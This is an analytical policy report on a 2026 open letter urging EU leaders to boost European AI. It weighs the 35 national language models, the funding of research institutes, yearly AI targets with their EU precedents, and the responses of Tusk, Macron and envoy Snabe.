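In the headline of her interview with Sankowski, Kostanic counts 35 national language models in Europe and calls none of them competitive. The headline does not define a national model. The EU has 27 countries, so the count must include more than one model from some countries, or models from outside the EU. Poland has at least two: PLLuM, which the government funds, and Bielik, which a volunteer group built with an academic computing centre in Kraków. Greece has Meltemi and its successor Krikri. A count that included university projects and every adapted version could easily pass 35, while a count of only government-commissioned models trained from scratch would be much lower.

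The distinction affects how much money pooling could save. Bulgaria's BgGPT adapts an open model from Google, and adapting a model is far cheaper than training a new one. The Dutch government gave €13.5 million to GPT-NL, which its developers are training from scratch. If all 35 had cost that much, the total would be about €470 million, which Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spend in less than seven hours. Pooling the money from every national project would still not pay for a competitor to the best American models.

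Sankowski's complaint about duplication is stronger when applied to people and organisations. In 2020, for example, the EU funded four networks of AI research centres and a fifth project to coordinate them. Engineers who can train a large model are scarce, and a country that employs eight of them on its own model may be keeping them from a bigger project that needs eighty.

Pooled projects can also duplicate one another. EuroLLM, which ELLIS members helped to build, covers all 24 official EU languages and has 22 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A second European project, OpenEuroLLM, is also building multilingual models. OpenEuroLLM (2026) reports that it has put shared datasets on several public supercomputers so that other teams don't have to collect and store the same text again. In June the Commission chose a third group, a consortium called EUROPA led by the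 Italian company Domyn, to build an open model for the same 24 languages. Petryszyn (2026), in *Unia Europejska chce mieć swój ChatGPT*, writes that competitors had to propose a model with more than 400 billion parameters. That is large for Europe, but DeepSeek's V3 had 671 billion in 2024.

### Why smaller countries want their own

Developers in California have little commercial reason to perfect a product for 1.3 million Estonians. In tests, open models have been weaker in Baltic and Slavic languages than in Romance and Germanic ones. Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė, Bergmanis and Pinnis (2025), in *Localizing AI*, tested open-weight models in Lithuanian, Latvian and Estonian. Some translated almost as well as the best commercial systems, but when writing freely, all the models made mistakes in at least one word in 20, an error rate too high for a court or a tax office. All three researchers have an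 interest in the result, because they work for Tilde, a Baltic company that sells language technology and has since built its own model.

The same researchers point out that data privacy concerns often keep public bodies from using commercial models hosted outside the EU. A ministry can avoid this problem by running any open-weight model on its own machines, so local control is a stronger reason to have local computers than to develop a local model.

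AlgorithmWatch's *Large language models as attributes of statehood* compares language models to the dictionaries and standard national languages that were often part of earlier state-building. Much of this work is recent in Central Europe. Slovakia, for example, got its etymological dictionary only in 2016. Governments now need to assemble large, well-edited collections of text, and nobody abroad is likely to do it for them. More text scraped from the web would probably not help much. Broadcasters, publishers and national archives hold better material, and they may be more willing to license it to a national institution than to an American company.

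The two sides could agree that each country would collect and check data in its own language, while a few well-equipped teams would train the large models for everyone. A small country would still need people able to test and adapt these models, and would have to trust a consortium led from Italy or Germany to give its language enough attention.

### What an institute could change by itself

When the Tübingen institute opened, the state's science minister, Petra Olschowski, said it could compete with the research departments of major AI companies (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, *Top European location for artificial intelligence*). Its budget makes that unlikely for expensive research. If 15 groups share €125 million over ten years, each gets about €830,000 a year, less than the average stock pay of one OpenAI employee. Six doctoral students would cost around €480,000 of that. If the group spent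 €200,000 of the rest renting chips at €2 an hour, it could run 11 of them all year. At that rate, it would need 28 years to match the chip-hours DeepSeek used to train V3. The group can also use its partners' machines, and a lot of good research needs only a few chips, but someone who wants to train the largest models would still have to leave.

Better pay would cost less than one might expect. Institutes of the size planned in Tübingen, one in each of the 27 EU countries, would together cost about €340 million a year and employ around 400 group leaders. Paying each group leader an extra €1 million a year would bring the total to roughly €740 million, about a third of what AI would receive from the next EU budget if it kept its earlier share of digital spending. It would be harder to justify to researchers in other fields, such as cancer, why their AI colleagues earn ten times as much.

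Building a gigafactory would cost far more, but an institute could rent computing power instead. At €2 per chip-hour, the €600 million set aside for RAISE would buy 300 million chip-hours, more than a hundred times what DeepSeek used for V3. If flagship institutes had a reliable claim on some of that time, they could offer researchers access to computing power that most universities cannot. The gigafactories do not exist yet, so institutes would have to rent from other suppliers for now.

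Canada offers some evidence on whether having other employers nearby helps keep researchers. In 2017 its government put C$125 million into a national AI strategy built around institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. Google DeepMind opened an office in Edmonton the same year and closed it in 2023. Richard Sutton, one of the field's most influential researchers, had helped lead the office and also had posts at the city's university and institute. He stayed in Edmonton after the office closed, and the institute gave him a reason to do so. A younger researcher without a professorship might have moved away with the company.

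Letting researchers work for both an institute and a company could be the cheapest way to keep them. Yann LeCun remained a professor at New York University while he led AI research at Meta, so the university did not have to match Meta's salary or computing power. The "deep collaborations" that The54 want with European companies could work the same way, but few European companies can pay what Meta does. If the institutes also allowed joint posts with American companies, they would keep more researchers in Europe, but those researchers would do some of their best work for foreign companies.

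## Would yearly targets bind EU leaders, and how have they answered the letter?

The first four priorities need new laws, money or institutes. The fifth, a set of targets for investment, compute, talent and adoption (how widely firms and public bodies use AI), would mainly require leaders to measure their own progress every year. The signatories justify this priority by arguing that Europe "can no longer be satisfied with simply regulating the technologies invented by others".

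Targets would not legally bind EU leaders who adopted them only in European Council conclusions. They could still change what governments do if a prime minister who missed them lost money or reputation. IO+'s summary of the demand mentions no penalty.

### Targets the EU already has

The EU already has a target under each of the four headings.

| Heading in the letter | Existing EU target | Latest result |
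|---|---|---|
| Investment | €20 billion a year of public and private money for AI during the 2020s | €12.7–16 billion in 2020; probably above €20 billion now |
| Compute | At least triple data-centre capacity within five to seven years of April 2025 | Too early to judge |
| Talent | 20 million computing specialists by 2030 | About 10 million in 2024 |
| Adoption | 75% of firms using AI, cloud services or big data by 2030 | 20% used AI in 2025 |

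The investment target dates from 2018 and shows how quickly a fixed sum can become irrelevant. Europe has probably met it, but the four largest American spenders expect to invest more than 30 times that amount this year. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors criticised the Commission and governments for not updating the target and for monitoring it poorly.

The adoption target belongs to the Digital Decade, a programme that Parliament and the Council of ministers enacted in 2022. Countries must submit national plans, and the Commission reports on them each year, but a country that falls behind pays no fine. In 2024 the Commission projected that only 17% of firms would use AI by 2030 if the trend continued. The share passed 17% in 2025. The target probably contributed little to this rise, since chatbots had become cheap and familiar. If the share kept rising by 6.5 percentage points a year,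 as it did between 2024 and 2025, it would reach about 52% in 2030.

Whether that would count as failure depends on how the law is read. A firm meets the legal definition if it uses any one of the three technologies, and about half of EU firms already buy cloud services. The Commission also reports AI use separately against the same 75% target, which makes the EU look much further behind. Such definitions would need to be settled before leaders adopted any targets, because afterwards every government would prefer the measure that made its own results look best.

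### The 3% target for research

The Lisbon Strategy is the closest precedent for a yearly review by heads of government. In March 2000 EU leaders promised to make the Union the most competitive knowledge-based economy in the world by 2010. Two years later, in Barcelona, they added a target of spending 3% of economic output on research and development, with two-thirds of the money coming from business.

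The EU spent about 1.8% in 2000 and 2.0% in 2010. Leaders then set the same target for 2020. Spending reached 2.3% that year and was about 2.2% in 2024. Meeting the target would take roughly €140 billion more a year at the economy's present size.

The Lisbon Strategy had much of what the signatories want. Leaders discussed progress every spring, and the Commission published indicators. But the leaders had promised a result they mostly did not control, because they could not order companies to do more research. The target also applied to the EU as a whole, so a country that spent only 1% of GDP on research was not individually responsible for missing it.

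Wim Kok, a former Dutch prime minister, reviewed the strategy for the EU in 2004. He blamed an overloaded agenda, poor coordination and a lack of determined political action, and he recommended that the Commission rank countries every year on 14 indicators. Governments disliked the idea, and the Commission left the rankings out when it relaunched the strategy in 2005. The Centre for European Reform published its own yearly scorecard, naming "heroes" and "villains", but after ten years of these scorecards the EU had still not reached 3%.

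Some countries did pass 3%, including Belgium, which was at about 2% in 2010. Belgium lets employers keep part of the income tax they withhold from researchers' pay. That tax break probably did more than the target, because the target also applied to countries that made no progress.

### When targets have worked

The EU did better with renewable energy. A 2009 directive set a target of 20% renewable energy by 2020 and gave each country its own legally binding share. The Commission could take a government to court for falling short. Renewables rose from about 10% in 2005 to 22% in 2020, and France was the only country to miss its national target. The increase was not all due to the law, because wind and solar power also became much cheaper and the pandemic reduced energy use in the final year. But each government had its own target and could directly affect the result through subsidies and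 planning permission.

The EU can make funding depend on meeting targets instead of making the targets legally binding. Under its pandemic recovery fund, the Commission paid governments only after they met agreed milestones, and withheld money when they did not. It has proposed a similar method for national plans in the 2028–2034 budget. A government that missed an AI target written into those plans could lose funding, whereas European Council conclusions carry no such penalty. However, governments might choose easy milestones, such as publishing an AI strategy, to make sure they were paid.

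On AI, leaders could more credibly make promises about what they decide themselves, such as how quickly data centres get permits, how much computing time start-ups get on public machines, and how many ministries buy AI services. They have far less control over total private investment, which can fall when share prices do.

### Counting Draghi's reforms, and the planned AI index

Mario Draghi's 2024 competitiveness report is a more recent test of whether outside scrutiny speeds up reform. The European Policy Innovation Council, a Brussels think tank, divided the report into 383 recommendations and checked the EU's progress on each. In September 2025, a year after publication, it found that the EU had fully implemented 43 of them (11%), partly implemented 77, and had not acted on 87. The other 176 were in progress. The implemented share has probably risen since, as lawmakers have finished work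 on several proposals.

The count gives every recommendation the same weight, so a minor technical change matters as much as creating a single capital market. The result also depends on whether a recommendation counts as done when a law is proposed or when it passes. The Commission can draft a law within months, but Parliament and the Council of ministers may need years to pass it, so counting proposals would show much more progress than counting laws.

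The54 plan to measure progress themselves. Kostanic reports that a new AI index "aims to force real accountability", and the group's website has a page called Progress. Stanford HAI already publishes a yearly AI Index that compares countries on investment, research and models. A European index would add most by recording what each government had promised and then done, much as Kok wanted. It would also need an independent compiler, because several signatories would gain from policies that might raise a country's score, and a government with a poor score would quickly point that out.

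### Tusk's summit in Warsaw

Donald Tusk is the only leader known to have answered the letter publicly. On 19 November, the day after the letter's release, he announced a high-level AI summit in Warsaw for early 2027. Rzeczpospolita's *Tusk chce zorganizować europejski szczyt AI w Polsce* (2026) describes the summit as a response to the 59 signatories. Tusk said he wanted coordinated action rather than another set of declarations, and would encourage other leaders to help organise the meeting.

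Tusk had made much the same case before the letter came out. In a statement that Money.pl's *Tak Tusk chce zrewolucjonizować AI. "Zacznijmy działać"* (2026) dates to 13 November, he suggested that EU countries could become 27 times more productive in AI by joining forces. That is optimistic, because pooling would give one project up to 27 times the budget of an average country but would not multiply what Europe gets for each euro. Warsaw Business Journal's *Tusk issues statement proposing unification of Europe on AI race* (2026) reports that he also called for leading AI research institutes and a working 28th regime, both of which are in the letter.

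Tusk therefore seems to have used the letter mainly as an occasion to present an idea he already had. He also already had ties to two of the signatories, Piotr Sankowski and Rafał Brzoska. A response from the German government would be better evidence of the letter's wider influence.

#### An "EMBL for AI"

Tusk's first proposal takes its name from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, which has its main site in Heidelberg and five others elsewhere in Europe. The laboratory is an intergovernmental organisation, not an EU body, and nearly 30 countries fund it according to their national income. Most of its scientists can stay no longer than nine years, after which many take their training back to national universities.

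Tusk wants a centre that combines European research with computing power, capital and leading specialists, mainly to develop sovereign European AI models. If it were structured like the biology laboratory, governments could found it by treaty without waiting for the EU budget, and it could set its own pay. The nine-year limit might also reassure smaller countries that they would not lose their best people permanently, although an AI researcher who leaves after nine years might well go to Google instead of returning home.

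The biology laboratory fits less well as a model on speed and cost. Scientists proposed it in the early 1960s, but governments didn't sign its treaty until 1973. Its budget is around €300 million a year, less than a thirtieth of the yearly cost of the "CERN for AI" that the Centre for Future Generations proposed. Developing a sovereign AI model would also involve releasing a product before a richer competitor does, which the laboratory never had to do.

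#### An "Airbus for AI"

The second proposal is a European consortium for industrial and "physical" AI, which runs factory equipment, robots and self-driving machines. Airbus began in 1970 as a partnership between French and German aircraft makers, and Spanish and British companies joined later. Each company built parts of the same aircraft. Governments lent money to develop new planes and got it back if the planes sold.

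Airbus did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. Its partners could wait that long because an airliner stays in production for decades and they had few competitors, but AI products can be out of date within a year. Factory AI also has many kinds of customer, and the companies that sell to them, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric, compete with one another. These companies would have to share data from their customers' machines, or at least agree on how to use it. Government support could also lead to a trade dispute with the United States, as it did for Airbus. In 2019 the World Trade Organization allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year because of subsidies to Airbus.

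France and Germany started a similar project for internet search in 2005, called Quaero. Germany left before the end of 2006 to run its own programme, and neither produced a rival to Google. Tusk's consortium has a better starting point because European companies are already strong in factory automation, but it would face the same disputes over which country gets the work.

No other government is known to have backed either proposal by early December. Tusk said he had discussed Europe's approach with President Macron and Ulf Kristersson of Sweden, but neither conversation amounts to a promise of money. He said he had stressed the need to build markets and infrastructure instead of relying on defensive regulation.

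### What other leaders have said and done

Neither von der Leyen nor Costa is known to have replied to the letter, although it was addressed to both. No formal reply from Parliament or detailed published criticism is known either, though individual members or commentators may have responded without attracting much notice. Two and a half weeks is a short time for an official answer, and the budget summit took up much of it.

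EU leaders discussed AI at an informal meeting in Dublin on 13 November, five days before the letter's release. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) calls it their first in-depth discussion of the subject. Costa said that the European Competitiveness Fund would be decisive for European AI. Eight days later, his budget draft proposed a smaller total than the Commission's.

In Dublin, von der Leyen said Europe was planning seven AI gigafactories, up from five, and expected to mobilise about €30 billion for them. The EU could provide at most €5.1 billion of that, because its support is limited to 17%. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* that the gigafactory plan had stalled. Von der Leyen also estimated that technological sovereignty more broadly would need at least €500 billion, more than twice what the Commission has proposed for the Competitiveness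 Fund, and promised a financing plan at the leaders' next meeting. Leaders also heard from Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI and from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist known for his warnings about AI, so they did not depend on the letter for expert advice.

Costa said the EU would return to the supervision of AI in February 2027. That would be an early opportunity to adopt the signatories' targets, if any government asked for them.

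At the Dublin meeting, Macron announced a summit of European technology leaders with the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten. The summit, called Tech Creators, took place in Paris on 2 December. That evening the French presidency published the attendees' appeal, Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026). It also announced EFAI, a public-private initiative for research on sovereign AI, and called it historic. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026) reported that eight European groups had joined forces there.

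Macron announced the summit before the letter appeared, so the summit was not a reply. EFAI could still meet part of the demand for better-funded AI research, but it could also overlap with Tusk's research centre. If France and Poland each seek partners for their own project, they will repeat the duplication that Sankowski complains about on a larger scale.

### Vittorio Colao's proposals

IO+ points out that several of the signatories' requests resemble proposals Vittorio Colao made in October. Colao ran the telecoms company Vodafone for ten years and was Italy's digital affairs minister in Draghi's government. Like The54, he called for a 28th regime and more computing capacity.

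It is unclear whether either influenced the other, since The54's website dates the letter to 15 October. Both could have drawn on older work. Enrico Letta, another former Italian prime minister, recommended an optional EU-wide company code in April 2024, and Draghi proposed a similar legal form for innovative companies that September. Founders, scientists and former ministers have backed the idea, but national governments still cut back EU Inc.

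### The warning of 12 to 18 months

In early December several outlets reported that Europe had at most 18 months to catch up in AI. One example is *Europa ma maksymalnie 18 miesięcy na nadrobienie zaległości w AI* (2026) in the Polish magazine PC Format, which credits Reuters. The warning came from Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, and was not a response to the letter. The Commission appointed him in June and expected a report in March 2027, but he delivered a shorter "blueprint" on 30 November because, he said, AI was developing too fast to wait.

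In a passage quoted in the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026), Snabe estimates that Europe has about 12 to 18 months to create momentum and direction if it is to be among the leaders in developing and using industrial AI responsibly. This is narrower than the headlines. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) described the claim as being about making up lost ground in general. Snabe accepts that Europe is far behind in developing AI and sees its chance in applying it. By the blueprint's count, the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, China 35, and Europe, including Britain, two.

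The headlines drew ridicule online. 观察者网's *追赶中美只剩12至18个月？* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, reports that one user compared Europe to a man in a bar boasting that he could knock out a grizzly bear. It notes that Snabe was not proposing to compete with the United States and China in every field, but adds that Europe is not alone in having industrial strength, since China is also putting AI into its factories.

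Snabe also set his own target of raising Europe's share of the world's AI computing power from under 5% to 15% by 2030. If the world total grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, Europe's capacity would have to grow almost 120-fold in four years. Even the generous forecast from Europe 2031 has the share peaking at 8%. This target is easy to check, but leaders could triple Europe's capacity several times over and still miss it if American companies kept building faster. He also recommends a European chip design company and European models for research and cybersecurity.

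The blueprint has no legal force, according to The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026). Von der Leyen responded the same day, saying European innovations had to reach hospitals, factories and farms within months instead of years. She had commissioned the blueprint herself, which helps explain why she answered Snabe much faster than she answered The54.

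Snabe also has an interest in the subject, because he chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which sells software and automation to factories and could benefit from the public funding he recommends. Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026) reported this concern in June. The European Commission's notice, *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, states that officials checked for conflicts beforehand, that the post is unpaid, and that he would suspend his roles at Google Cloud and the American AI company C3.ai, though he kept his role at Siemens.

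Snabe's figure of 12 to 18 months has no known calculation behind it and is best read as an experienced executive's judgement. Counted from 30 November, the period ends between late November 2027 and the end of May 2028. The next long-term budget starts in January 2028, and its new programmes will need several more months to choose projects and pay out money. If Snabe is right about the timing, almost nothing leaders agree for 2028–2034 would arrive soon enough, and the signatories' smaller request, to spend existing EU technology budgets on European suppliers, would be more urgent.
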